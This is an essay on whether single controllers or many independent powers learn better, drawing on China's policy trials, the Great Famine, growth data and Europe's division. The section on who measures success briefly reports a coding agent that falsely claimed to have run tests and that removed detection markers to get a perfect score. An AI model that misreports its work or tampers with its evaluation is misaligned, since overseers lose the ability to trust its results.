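A single government can run many experiments of this kind and drop much of what it tries, as China's has done. The central government tries a policy in selected places, often in several waves, before deciding whether to extend it nationwide. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, used 19,812 government documents to identify 633 such trials, which 98 central ministries and commissions began between 1980 and 2020. About 46 per cent of the completed trials never led to a national policy.

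It was less good at choosing where to experiment. The commission that coordinates many of these trials says that test sites should be fairly representative of the country, but in 80.7 per cent of the trials the sites were richer, on average, than the places left out. The carbon-trading pilot, for example, began in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and a few other highly developed places. Complexity doesn't explain the bias, since the simpler trials were slightly more skewed towards richer places than the complicated ones.

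Wang and Yang trace nearly half of the bias to officials' careers and connections. Officials who took part in a successful trial were 22.3 per cent more likely to be promoted, and cities joined more trials when their leaders had more to gain from promotion. Ministries assigned 28.8 per cent more trials to a province after gaining a minister who had once worked there full-time. Places with recent unrest were less likely to become test sites, so the government learned less about places where a policy might meet resistance.

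Officials also worked to make the trials succeed. Local governments spent about 5 per cent more in the policy area being tested. Places that adopted a policy later, when it went national, did not increase their spending in the same way.

The central government seems to have only partly allowed for all this when it read the results. Wang and Yang looked at counties whose income from land sales rose for reasons unrelated to the trial, such as a change in national interest rates. If a test county's land income doubled, the policy was 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. A mid-trial change to a leader with stronger career incentives had a similar effect. In both cases the government credited the policy with results that had other causes.

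The effect on local growth was 74 per cent smaller in places that adopted a policy after roll-out than in the test sites. Some shrinkage would occur even with honest trials, because a government that picks the policies with the best results also tends to pick lucky ones. But the skewed sites and the extra effort are good reasons to think the government was also misled. According to Wang and Yang, the American states that adopted new policies early were much closer to representative.

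One long trial had a better outcome, because the government did not expand a reform that had looked good in early results. Between 2003 and 2013, the reform put more than 1,100 Chinese counties directly under their provinces and gave them more control of their budgets. The first counties to join were much richer than average and gained from it, but later waves brought in poorer counties, which lost. Wang and Yang estimate that extending the reform to every county would have had no net effect on growth. The government ended the trial in 2015 without doing so, though the later results may not have been the reason.

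Few trials are explicitly cancelled, and most failures just stop spreading. This spares officials from admitting a mistake, which probably makes them more willing to experiment, but it also makes it harder for other places to learn from the failures.

Chinese promotion incentives reduce the free-riding that worries theorists of federalism, because ambitious officials want to run trials. Wang and Yang suggest that China may even run too many. But the same ambition gives officials a reason to inflate the results. Wang and Yang's study doesn't measure whether China would have done better or worse by adopting policies nationally without trials.

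### When the centre stops rewarding experiments

These 633 trials had central approval. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026) also covers policies that never reached Beijing. It traced 115,679 policies through 3.7 million Chinese documents from 2004 to 2020. About 80 per cent of new policies first appeared at the local level, and nearly a quarter of those later became national pilots or directives.

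Rivalry between officials both helped and hindered the spread of policies. Officials promoted policies they had invented, and when the inventor of a policy left office, the rate at which other places adopted it fell by about 40 per cent. But cities were less likely to learn from each other when their leaders had similar ages and careers and were competing for the same kind of post. Luo and colleagues give the example of Shanghai, which auctions car licence plates, and Beijing, which distributes them by lottery.

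After 2013, the central government took more control. Until then, officials' promotion prospects were about 8 per cent better for each additional standard deviation of innovation. That advantage disappeared, and officials who complied quickly with central orders gained a similar one instead. Local governments became twice as likely to copy central directives word for word. In Wang and Yang's data, the number of new centrally approved trials peaked at 76 in 2013 and had nearly halved by 2020, partly because some ministries had taken direct control of their local offices.

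Central direction could force competing cities to learn from one another, but it could also impose unsuitable policies. Luo and colleagues estimated that the costs were more than four times as large as the benefits, with about 400 billion yuan in lost output. Industrial policies that came from the top were 18 to 22 per cent less well matched to local industry and investment. For example, provinces with little wind had to build wind farms. The estimate covers industrial policy and leaves out any strategic or political purpose that central control may have served.

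The change shows that exploration under one controller lasts only as long as the controller wants it. It can't show how China compares with a group of rival states, because the same party ruled China throughout. Chinese cities could also still copy foreign experiments after 2013, which the provinces of a world government couldn't do.

### How much should groups share?

Independent groups may search badly if they copy one another too quickly. In *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise*, Lazer and Friedman simulated agents working on a complex problem, where small improvements can lead to a dead end far from better solutions. Less successful agents copied more successful ones. Networks that spread information quickly did better at first but worse in the long run, because everyone soon copied the best early solution and stopped looking elsewhere. In slower networks, different parts of the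 network kept working on different solutions.

Experiments with people have had more mixed results. Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, ran 256 online sessions in which groups of 16 people searched for the best solution to a problem and saw the results of their neighbours in a network. They chose a problem that should have favoured networks that spread information slowly, but the fast ones did better. People didn't copy as mechanically as the simulated agents do, and the network's structure affected how much they explored. Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015), in *Facts and Figuring*, also used 16-person networks, and separated the search for information from the search for explanations. In tightly clustered networks, people gathered more varied information but came up with less varied theories.

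*Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) describes an experiment in which groups of six developed solutions by building on earlier discoveries. In some groups everyone could learn from everyone else, while others were split into smaller subgroups with limited contact. Members of the fully connected groups copied the most successful person, and their solutions soon became similar. The partly connected groups pursued several approaches and combined them into complex solutions that no fully connected group found.

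These results conflict less than they seem to. Separation helps most when the final solution must combine ideas from different lines of work, or when people copy each other so eagerly that they abandon those lines too early. If people keep exploring even when they can see each other's work, fast communication mostly saves them time. In both cases, the experimenters decided who could see whose work, and no group could conquer another or take its members. The results are therefore weak evidence about rivalry between sovereign states. They do support some separation, which a single authority could provide by letting its provinces or laboratories work separately for a time before comparing their work.

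### One operator, many populations

Some AI search programs combine separation with a single controller. FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), uses a language model to write variations on computer programs. Separate software runs and scores each new program, and the best ones become the starting point for further variations. To stop the programs from becoming alike, FunSearch divides them into "islands" that evolve separately. It periodically clears the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with a successful program from a surviving island.

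The researchers used FunSearch on the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a certain kind of grid with no three on a line. In eight dimensions, it found a set of 512 points, while the largest previously known had 496.

AlphaEvolve, a successor that Google DeepMind announced in 2025, also uses islands, and it keeps the best program of each of several different kinds. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous record. It did worse when its developers switched off the evolutionary process and had it start from the same initial program every time. But that change stopped improvements from accumulating as well as removing the variety, so we can't tell from it how much the variety contributed.

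*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests this more directly, using a coding agent that rewrites its own code and tries each new version on programming tasks. The agent keeps an archive of working versions, including mediocre ones, and any of them can become the parent of a new version. Over 80 rounds, its score on one set of tasks rose from 20 to 50 per cent. Some ancestors of the best version had scored worse than their own parents. When the researchers removed the archive, so that each new version could only build on the latest one, the agent's final score was much lower, because a bad early change left it with a poor starting point.

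A single operator controls everything in these programs, including which variants survive. So variety doesn't always require independent powers. A controller that understands its value can maintain it on purpose. This is probably the best evidence that a singleton could keep improving.

### Who measures success?

All three programs depend on a score that arrives quickly and means the same thing every time. A computer can check whether a set of points contains three in a line, and neither the language model nor the operator can change the answer. A school reform, by contrast, may take fifteen years to show its effects, and people disagree about what those effects should be.

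Measurement errors reduce the benefit of trying many options. In the earlier example, the best of the ten independent projects scored 1.54 on average. If the controller measures each project with a random error as large as the real differences between projects, the one that looks best will appear to score about 2.18, but its true score will average 1.09. If the errors are three times as large as the real differences, the apparent winner will seem to score almost 4.9 but will really score about 0.5. A government that trusts these measurements will think its experiments are going much better than they are.

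Deliberate manipulation is harder to deal with than random error. Zhang and colleagues once asked their agent to reduce a fault in which it claimed to have run tests it had not run. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring software used to detect the fault. Chinese officials who put extra money into a trial did something similar, although some may have sincerely wanted the policy to work. In both cases, rewarding high scores also rewarded ways of raising the score without improving the result.

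The operator of FunSearch needs no rivals because it can check mathematically which program is better. A government has no such test for its policies, and one with full control controls the statistics, the choice of test sites and the careers of the people who report the results. It can give some of that control away, for instance to independent auditors or to researchers who pick the sites at random. Friedrich Hayek argued that competition reveals facts that nobody would otherwise know. A government with rivals cannot easily hide emigration or falsify its neighbours' growth. Emigration and growth are crude measures, though, and a state can score well on them for bad reasons, for example by plundering a neighbour.

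## Do governments without internal checks make worse mistakes?

From Plato to Marx, political philosophers mostly asked who should rule. In *The open society and its enemies revisited*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1988) wanted to ask the more practical question of how a country can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. He defended majority votes only as the best method anyone had found for dismissing a government, and didn't claim that voters would usually be right.

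Popper's test concerns the last step of correction, replacing the decision-maker, but the possibility of being replaced also affects what a government does before then. In *On the Theory of Democracy*, a 1987 essay for Der Spiegel, he argued that a government has a strong incentive to keep people content if they can throw it out, and loses that incentive once it knows they can't easily do so.

A highly centralised government can pass this test. In Denmark, a unitary democracy, the national parliament can overrule any local council, but voters can dismiss the national government. An autocracy, meaning a government that its people cannot remove peacefully, fails the test even if it has many foreign enemies.

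Popper even wanted to concentrate responsibility within a democracy. He preferred two large parties to many small ones, because a party that governs alone can't blame its partners, and a party that loses badly has to rethink its ideas. Under proportional representation, a party that has lost its majority can often stay in office by finding a small ally. But a coalition whose members must all agree works like the hierarchies in Sah and Stiglitz's models, so it should adopt fewer bad policies than a single party would. When it does adopt one, though, voters find it harder to know which party to punish.

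Project Syndicate's *Democracy without Democrats* raises the objection to Popper's definition that the losers of an election may believe in democracy while the winners do not. Popper answered that no majority, however large, should have the right to abolish the rule that lets people dismiss a government. That principle is good, but it works only if courts, soldiers and officials obey it when the winners tell them not to.

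### Bad news on its way to the top

Voters can punish a mistake, and governments can correct one, only if they know about it. Autocrats often don't know, because the people who could tell them are afraid to. Suppose harvests fail in 20 of the 100 districts that report to the capital. If the ruler punishes officials who report failure, officials in perhaps 15 of those 20 districts will claim success. The ruler then hears of five failures and can't tell which of the other 95 reports are false. Punishing more officials makes the reports even less reliable.

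The Soviet government executed the civil servants in charge of its 1937 census because it didn't like the results, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* Officials' ambition can also distort the information a ruler receives, as it did with the results of China's policy trials.

### China's famine of 1959–61

The worst known case is the famine in China that killed between 16.5 and 45 million people, nearly all of them in the countryside. By the late 1950s the central government controlled how people grew, distributed and ate food. It had banned private trade and private stores of grain and stopped peasants from moving away, so if it took too much from a village, the villagers had no other way to get food.

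In 1957 Mao Zedong invited criticism of the Communist Party and then punished the critics in the Anti-Rightist Campaign. By the time the campaign ended in 1958, the party had branded nearly half a million people as rightists. Criticising the compulsory collection of grain was one of the surest ways to be branded. Mao then launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to raise farm and factory output very quickly. Local officials competed to announce record harvests, and their reports inflated the national grain total by 88 per cent in 1958 and 59 per cent in 1959. Their villages' grain quotas rose with the reported harvests, so officials had to collect grain that didn't exist. They accused farmers of hiding it and searched their homes.

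He and Wu (2025), in *The Shadow Cost of State Violence*, tested whether the purge made this worse. They took the number of purge victims in 1,389 counties from local histories, and compared how grain collection and death rates changed during the Great Leap in counties with more and fewer victims. They counted a county as over-collected if it kept less than 165 kilograms of grain per person per year. An increase from 55 to 226 victims raised the probability of over-collection by 11 percentage points and the predicted death rate in a famine year from 26 to 28 per thousand. Officials in heavily purged counties were also more likely to exaggerate their harvests. He and Wu found no sign that the purge increased the turnover of county party secretaries, so it doesn't seem to have had these effects by putting more fanatical people in charge.

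An increase of two deaths per thousand is small compared with the rise in the average county death rate, from between 10 and 13 per thousand in normal years to 28 in 1960. But comparing counties can measure only the effect of the extra fear in counties with more purge victims. Officials everywhere had watched the purge, and this method can't detect an effect that all counties shared.

The evidence that ambition led officials to take more grain is weaker. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) found that provincial leaders with a promotion still in reach collected more grain than full members of the party's Central Committee. But the journal that published it, the American Political Science Review, later issued an *Expression of Concern* (2023), warning that errors may make its core findings unreliable and that the original data are no longer available. An earlier retest,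 *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung, 2014), compared officials ranked just above and just below the cutoff for full membership, and also found that career incentives affected how much grain they took.

### How a fixed quota starved the best farmland

Lies and fear don't fully explain who died. In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) estimate that the countryside still had about 2,329 calories per person per day after the 1959 collection. They estimate that people needed 1,871 for heavy labour and healthy child development, and 804 to prevent deaths. There was enough food on average, so some places must have had far too little. Surprisingly, these were the places that grew the most grain per person.

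Meng and colleagues attribute this to how the government set its quotas. It fixed them before the harvest, using estimates based on earlier years, and took a larger share from more productive regions. They illustrate the effect with two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tons of food. One year in five, the harvest is 20 per cent smaller in both regions. The government expects harvests to average 240 tons in region A and 163 in region B, and sets fixed quotas that should leave each region and the city with about 134 tons.

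| | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Poor harvest | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Grain taken or supplied every year | −106 | −29 | +134 |
| Food after a normal harvest | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Food after a poor harvest | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In a poor year, region A goes hungry even though it grows the most food. The two regions still produce 336 tons, or 112 for each of the three places, which is enough for everybody. If the government had waited to measure the harvest, it could have taken 88 tons from A and 24 from B, and nobody would have starved.

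To test this, Meng and colleagues used data from 19 provinces between 1954 and 1964. Because the official harvest figures from the Great Leap were unreliable, they reconstructed harvests from weather, land and population. Death rates were higher where the harvest fell further below what the government would have expected. In what they call a rough calculation, they estimate that the fixed quotas account for 32 to 43 per cent of the famine deaths. The calculation can't separate the harm done by taking too much grain from the harm done by sending relief too late. They also checked the pattern in 511 counties by counting how many people born in each year were still alive in 1990, because officials in 1959 could not have falsified that count. Counties with good natural conditions for growing grain had fewer survivors among people born in the famine years.

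He and Wu's county records show a lower average. In their data, rural areas kept less than 165 kilograms of food per person during the famine, or about 1,620 calories a day on Meng and colleagues' conversion. That is still about twice Meng and colleagues' survival level, so mass starvation is hard to explain even at this lower average unless the food was very unevenly distributed.

### Why nobody adjusted the quotas

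Slow administration was part of the reason. The government often needed more than a year to verify a harvest, so its targets relied on figures at least two years old. A committee of about seven men made almost every decision about grain, and Mao cut its meetings from twice a week to six times a year. The purge had removed many of the statisticians who could have made better forecasts.

Meng and colleagues suggest that the rigidity was also useful to the government. Local leaders under-reported their harvests to keep grain or over-reported them to impress their superiors. A fixed quota gave them less reason to do either, because their latest report wouldn't change what they owed. Ignoring current reports protected the government from false ones, but it also left the government with no quick way to learn about a real disaster.

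The warnings that did reach the top had little effect. At a meeting of party leaders in Lushan in July 1959, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned of a possible famine. The autumn grain collection was still months away, so acting on his warning could have saved many lives. Many of the leaders did not believe that harvests had fallen, and Mao had Peng dismissed. The government took a larger share of the 1959 harvest than of the 1958 harvest, and village grain stores ran out early in 1960.

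The Chinese government began to respond systematically to the famine only in the summer of 1960, after a large proportion of the deaths had occurred. It let households cook and store their own food again, sent workers back to their villages and sometimes ignored the black market. In 1961 it ended the famine by sending large amounts of grain to the countryside. It drew down about 30 million tons of reserves, enough to feed some 180 million people for a year at 165 kilograms each, though poor roads would have made it hard to get all the grain to the right villages in time. China also became a net importer of grain.

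The Chinese government did learn something. It cut its share of the harvest from almost 30 per cent in 1960 to about 10 per cent by 1965, and it never brought back the most extreme policies. But it blamed bad weather and corrupt local officials instead of admitting its mistake, and it let peasants punish the officials. Mao led the party until his death in 1976.

### Would a free press have prevented it?

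The economist Amartya Sen thought so. He wrote in the Los Angeles Times (1998) that no substantial famine has ever occurred in a democratic country with a relatively free press. In *Democracy as a Universal Value* (Sen, 1999), he argued that famines are easy to prevent if a government makes a serious effort, and that a government facing elections, opposition parties and independent newspapers has to make that effort. In this argument, the press tells the government what is happening and tells voters whether the government is doing anything about it.

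Sen compared independent India with British India and with China, as ThePrint recounts. British India had repeated famines, the last big one in Bengal in 1943, while independent India had no major ones. China was also independent, but it had no elections or free press, and it had the largest famine in history. India stayed poor for decades after independence, so wealth alone can't explain why its major famines stopped. But the comparison with British India can't isolate the effect of a free press, because the end of the Second World War and of colonial rule changed much else.

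Several critics have looked for exceptions. Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, disputes Sen's account of India by pointing to the Bihar famine of 1966–67. Rubin (2008), in *The Malawi 2002 Famine*, describes a famine that occurred despite a free press, competing political institutions and a government that paid close attention to food. He attributes it mainly to worsening relations with the foreign donors on whom Malawi's weak government depended. Even a government that voters would punish for doing nothing may be unable to prevent a famine if it lacks grain or money.

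Plümper and Neumayer (2007) argue in *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid* that even an elected government may find it rational to ignore a famine. If the hungry are few, or belong to a group whose votes the government doesn't need, helping them may lose it more support than it gains. On this view, democracy reduces famine deaths but doesn't prevent them all, which fits the record better than Sen's absolute claim. The death tolls in Bihar and Malawi were both far below China's.

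The press may help even if it is not very free. Crooked Timber's *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005) defends Sen with the case of Zimbabwe under Robert Mugabe, where the government censored and harassed journalists but newspapers would still have reported a famine. Mugabe's government would have found it much harder to suppress the news than China's did in 1959.

Elections and newspapers are probably worse at correcting slow failures than sudden ones. Sen acknowledged that China had in other ways been much more successful than India, even before its economic reforms. Chronic malnutrition may kill people every year without any single event for newspapers to report, and voters who have always lived with it have no sudden change to blame on the government.

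### Do autocracies have more varied results?

A famine is one case, chosen because it was terrible, and some autocracies have done very well. Sah's theory of volatility predicts both. Almeida and Ferreira (2002) tested the theory with growth rates in *Democracy and the variability of economic performance*. They found that growth differed more among autocracies than among democracies, and also varied more over time within each autocracy. Both the best and the worst performers were more likely to be autocracies. The blog Bet On It reports in *Democracy, Dictatorship, and the Variance of Growth* that the variance was 4.5 times as large in dictatorships, so the standard deviation was about twice as large.

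Other economists reached similar conclusions using different methods. Ahmed Mushfiq Mobarak's *Democracy, Volatility, and Economic Development* (2005) estimated the causes of volatility and growth together, and found that democracy made growth steadier and that volatility reduced growth. VoxEU's *Democracy, diversification, and growth reversals* looks at shorter swings. Jordan, for example, had periods of rapid growth and steep decline that look like stagnation when viewed over thirty years as a whole. The article links such reversals to a lack of democracy, partly because undemocratic governments often protect established firms, which leaves the economy dependent on a few industries.

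That last explanation supplements Sah's theory but also poses a problem for it. An oil exporter may have a dictator and volatile growth, but its growth would rise and fall with the oil price even if its rulers never made a mistake. Evidence that autocracies are volatile therefore doesn't establish that concentrated authority causes the volatility.

The deaths of leaders provide better evidence on that point. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 57 national leaders who died in office from accidents or natural causes. The timing of such deaths has little to do with growth, whereas a leader may lose power in an election or coup because the economy is doing badly. If leaders made no difference, growth should not have changed unusually after these deaths. In autocracies it did, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse, especially where no parties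 or legislature limited the leader. They found no clear effect in democracies. They estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than average raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. This is close to what Sah's comparison with investment managers would predict.

### Is the average the same?

Sah's simplest case assumed that centralised and less centralised societies do equally well on average. Many early studies did find that democracy had little or no effect on average growth. The best-known challenge to these findings is *Democracy Does Cause Growth* by Acemoglu, Naidu, Restrepo and Robinson, which uses data on 175 countries (summarised in Ribeiro, 2021, *What is the effect of democracy on economic growth?*). Countries often become democratic during an economic crisis, so simply comparing them before and after can give the wrong answer. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore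 compared countries whose incomes had followed similar paths in the preceding years. They estimate that becoming a democracy makes a country about 20 per cent richer after 25 years than it would otherwise have been, or roughly 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year.

That is evidence that average growth differs between democracies and autocracies, but it doesn't isolate the effect of having more decision-makers, because a new democracy usually changes its schools, health services, civil rights and investment too. The estimate is also an average over many countries, so some autocracies could still grow faster than any democracy.

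Studying a single country avoids some of the problems of comparing different ones. *Democracy, economic growth and volatility in Brazil* uses data from 1900 to 2022 and finds that democracy raised growth and reduced volatility, though the volatility result was less robust. Brazil changed regime only a few times, so the results depend heavily on what else was happening in those years.

### When governments report their own results

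All these comparisons depend on growth figures, and autocracies have more freedom to falsify them. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, checked official figures against satellite measurements of light at night. Places generally get brighter as their economies grow, and governments can't easily alter the satellite data. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35 per cent, so one whose economy grew by 4 per cent would report 5.4 per cent.

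Martinez told VOA (2022) that democracies have journalists, opposition legislators and freedom of information requests to check government figures. Autocracies may lack all three. In China, provincial party secretaries have a further temptation to inflate the figures, because their promotion depends closely on their provinces' economic performance (Persson and Zhuravskaya).

Exaggeration affects the evidence for both of Sah's predictions. It makes the average growth of autocracies look higher than it is, but it could make the spread look either wider or narrower. If every autocracy multiplied its true growth by 1.35, the variance would look about 1.8 times too large, and correcting for this would reduce the ratio of 4.5 to about 2.5. But *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2017), an earlier draft, found that governments exaggerate more when growth is low. That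 would hide some of the worst years and make autocracies look more stable than they are. The spread is probably still wider in autocracies, but the exact ratio is unreliable.

Democracies sometimes overstate their growth too. In a CESifo working paper, Ho Fai Chan and colleagues used the same kind of satellite data to look for false growth figures there. They found that overstating growth by about 1 per cent preceded a rise of about 0.5 per cent in the share of voters who intended to support the government.

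### Neighbours as a yardstick

Even with accurate figures, voters can't tell from the figures alone whether their government is to blame for a tax increase. Taxes may go up because of waste or because costs have risen in ways no government could have avoided. Timothy Besley and Anne Case (1995), in *Incumbent Behavior*, argued that voters in American states therefore compare their state with its neighbours, which face similar costs. If the neighbours have raised taxes too, unavoidable costs are a more likely explanation. Economists call the pressure this comparison puts on governments yardstick competition.

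A simple calculation shows how much comparing neighbouring states can help. Suppose that unavoidable costs change taxes with a standard deviation of 3 per cent and affect neighbouring states equally, while waste varies independently between states with a standard deviation of 2 per cent. In a state with no neighbours, waste accounts for only about 31 per cent of the variance in taxes, so a tax rise is weak evidence about the governor. If voters compare their state with the average of four neighbours, the shared costs cancel out, and their own governor's waste accounts for 80 per cent of the variance in the difference. But if all five governors waste money in the same way at the same time, the waste cancels out too, and voters cannot detect it by comparing states.

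Besley and Case tested the idea with American data from 1960 to 1988. Governors who raised taxes were more likely to lose office, but the effect was smaller if neighbouring states had also raised theirs. Governors who could stand again responded to their neighbours' tax changes, while those who had reached their term limit did not. This suggests that the governors were mainly concerned about votes. If they had mainly feared that taxpayers would move away, those in their last term should have responded too.

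This process requires neither conflict nor independent states. American states share an army and a federal government, and a world government could have provinces with the same freedom to set taxes. It would have to publish honest figures and let voters choose their own provincial leaders. Kayser and Peress found that voters in national elections make similar comparisons with foreign countries.

### When the critics leave

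Neighbours also give people somewhere to go, which can weaken internal checks. Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) distinguishes between leaving a declining organisation (exit) and staying to complain (voice). Economists usually expect the threat of exit to improve performance. Hirschman began to doubt this in Nigeria, where the railway kept performing badly despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries, so the railway lost its most effective critics. The lost fares mattered little because the state covered the railway's losses.

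Similarly, if the people with the most education, energy and money leave a country, those who remain may be less able to organise against the government. Some rulers have been glad to see their opponents go. Exit therefore helps more when the government needs the people who leave and enough critics stay behind.

Exit and voice can also strengthen each other. Hirschman later wrote about East Germany, where emigration to the West had weakened the opposition for decades. In 1989 so many people left at once that the exodus alarmed those who stayed and helped bring them out to protest. The government fell without a war, though no election could have removed it. East Germans had been able to compare their country with a richer neighbour, and they had somewhere to go.

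The contrast between North Korea and South Korea is even greater. North Korea's economy is about one-sixtieth the size of the South's, according to VOA, and satellite images show the country almost completely dark at night. A famine in the 1990s killed perhaps two to three million people, about a tenth of the population, yet the same family has stayed in power. The government keeps most people from leaving and limits what they can learn about the South, so the South's success creates little public pressure on the government.

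Mao's China also faced rivals, including the United States and Taiwan, and its alliance with the Soviet Union was breaking down. International competition did not protect the peasants and may have made matters worse. Mao wanted to catch up with the industrial powers quickly, and the government exported grain in exchange for industrial equipment and expertise. Those exports took only about 2 per cent of the harvest in the late 1950s, but some historians think that officials' determination to meet export targets contributed to the government taking too much grain from the peasants in 1959.

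## Did rivalry between states help Europe overtake China?

The industrial powers that Mao wanted to catch up with had once been behind China, which for much of history was the most economically developed region in the world. China also usually had a single government. Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018) calculate in *Unified China and Divided Europe* that one authority ruled everything between the Mongolian steppe and the South China Sea for 1,008 of the first 1,800 years AD. After Rome fell, no empire held a large part of Europe together for more than a few decades, and by 1300 Europe had 114 independent states. Yet Europe industrialised first, and many historians and economists think its division was one reason.

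### From Hume to Scheidel

In 1742 the philosopher David Hume asked why the sciences had progressed so slowly in China, which had so much learning to build on. His essay, *Of the Rise and Progress of the Arts and Sciences*, attributes this to China's political and cultural unity. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Hume on the Rise And Progress of the Arts And Sciences* (2022), Hume calls China "one vast empire, speaking one language, governed by one law". He argues that the authority of a teacher such as Confucius spread easily across it, and that later generations did not dare to dispute what their ancestors had believed. Hume's worry was about correlated errors, so it would also apply to two states that revered the same teacher, and might not apply to a single state with several languages and religions.

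The historian E. L. Jones developed the argument in *The European Miracle* (1981). Jared Diamond made it famous in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), where he wrote that in China "a decision by one despot could and repeatedly did halt innovation". In *Escape from Rome* (2019), Walter Scheidel argues that Europe's later growth was possible because nobody managed to rebuild the Roman Empire. These writers draw on several mechanisms, some better supported by evidence than others.

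Joel Mokyr emphasises that European thinkers could move when a ruler or a church turned against them, as John Locke did when he fled to the Dutch Republic in 1683. Galileo was under house arrest and couldn't leave, but a Dutch firm printed his last book in 1638. Mokyr adds that scholars shared Latin and wrote to one another across borders, so a book published in Leiden had readers in countries whose rulers disliked it. Europe would have gained much less from its political division if its scholars could not read foreign books. It resembled one of Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchies, because an idea needed only one government to tolerate it.

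Philip Hoffman emphasises war, describing Europe as a tournament in which rulers spent heavily on fighting one another, learned from experience, and eliminated states that could not keep up. China's later history shows what can happen when such competition stops. In 1755 the Qing dynasty conquered the Zunghars, the last major nomadic empire in Asia. Qing military spending then shrank in real terms until the 1850s, according to Ko and colleagues, and Britain easily defeated China in the First Opium War of 1839–42. But better guns explain Europe's conquests better than its wealth. Military technology did have some civilian benefits, such as John Wilkinson's machine for boring cannon, which also made accurate cylinders for James Watt's steam engines.

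Rivalry might also have discouraged rulers from arbitrary seizures, such as confiscating cargoes or refusing to repay loans, because merchants who feared for their property could move it elsewhere. But it probably did not restrain taxation as a whole, since European rulers took much more in tax than Chinese ones did. Ko and colleagues put average tax revenue per person in 1750 at 58 grams of silver in Europe and 11.8 in China, or about 27 and 6 per cent of a bare subsistence budget. The Dutch, who were among the richest people in Europe, paid 189 grams.

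### The end of the Ming voyages

Diamond's main example of one decision binding a whole civilisation is the Ming dynasty's decision to end its ocean voyages. Between 1405 and 1433 it sent seven large fleets under the admiral Zheng He to Southeast Asia, India, Arabia and East Africa, some with more than 20,000 people. In Diamond's account, the court eunuchs who had backed the fleets then lost a power struggle, and their opponents ended the voyages, dismantled the shipyards and banned ocean-going shipping. No other Chinese state could continue the voyages, because one court governed the whole coast.

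Diamond contrasts this with Columbus, who could take his plan from one ruler to another. The king of Portugal turned him down, as did Ferdinand and Isabella of Spain before they agreed in 1492. But the story also shows how a polyarchy accepts bad projects. The experts who advised against the voyage were right that Columbus had greatly underestimated the distance to Asia. He survived because a continent he didn't know about lay on his route. His voyage enriched Spain and was a disaster for the people already living in the Americas.

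Historians generally find the Ming decision to stop the voyages more reasonable than Diamond does. The fleets were very expensive, and the government had also been paying for a new capital at Beijing, a war in Vietnam and campaigns against the Mongols, who were dangerous enough to capture the emperor in 1449. The voyages brought in little money. Their main purpose was to win tribute and recognition from foreign rulers, and they mostly followed routes that Asian merchants had used for centuries.

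It is also unclear how much China lost by ending the voyages. Chinese merchants kept trading with Southeast Asia, often illegally. The first Ming emperor's ban on private overseas trade probably did more harm. He imposed it in 1371, more than thirty years before the first voyage, and it stayed in force, with varying strictness, until the government legalised much of the trade in 1567. By then it had helped to turn merchants into smugglers and pirates. The ban is a better example of a bad decision that bound a whole civilisation than the end of the voyages is. The government corrected it without a foreign conquest, but took nearly two hundred years to do so.

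A divided China might have kept its navy. The Southern Song dynasty, which lost northern China to a rival in 1127, founded a permanent navy a few years later and encouraged sea trade, partly for revenue. A separate southern state in the fifteenth century would have had similar reasons to maintain a fleet, but might not have used it to explore.

### When is one empire safer than several states?

Ko and colleagues think division helped Europe for reasons that don't depend on rivals being more inventive. In their model, a continent is a line with people spread evenly along it, and invaders threaten one end or both. Each state decides where to put its capital and how strong an army to keep. Rulers want to keep as much revenue as they can, but people revolt if too few of them are safe.

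A simplified version shows why the direction of the threat matters. Suppose the line is 1 unit long. An army with strength M at the capital costs M², and its strength at distance t from the capital is M − 4t². A frontier is safe if the army's strength there is at least 1.

- If invaders threaten both ends, an empire puts its capital in the middle and needs an army of strength 2, which costs 4. Two states with capitals a quarter of the way from each end need armies of strength 1.25, which cost about 1.6 each, or 3.1 in total.
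- If invaders threaten only one end, the empire can move its capital to a quarter of the way from that end and pay 1.6. Two states still pay 3.1, because the sheltered one has to arm against its neighbour. The exposed one has to pay for its defence from half the continent's taxes.

Before 1800 all the major invasions of China came from the north. Europe faced Vikings from the north, Arabs and later Turks from the south and south-east, and Magyars and Mongols from the east. Ko and colleagues tested the theory on about two thousand years of Chinese records. Each additional nomadic attack per decade was associated with a long-run increase of 6 to 8 percentage points in the probability that China was unified.

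Europe's advantage in the model depends on slow transport. If armies lost strength over distance at a tenth of the rate, the empire in the example could guard both ends for about 1.2, while the two states would pay 2.1.

The empire does better in peacetime because it has no rivals to arm against, and its ruler may find that low taxes are a cheaper way to prevent revolts than a larger army. People have more to spend on raising children, so the population grows faster. But the empire protects only as many people as it must to prevent a revolt. Rival states already have armies to use against one another when invaders come, and those armies usually protect a larger share of the continent than the empire's would. Europe's resilience was therefore partly a by-product of military spending that was wasteful in peacetime.

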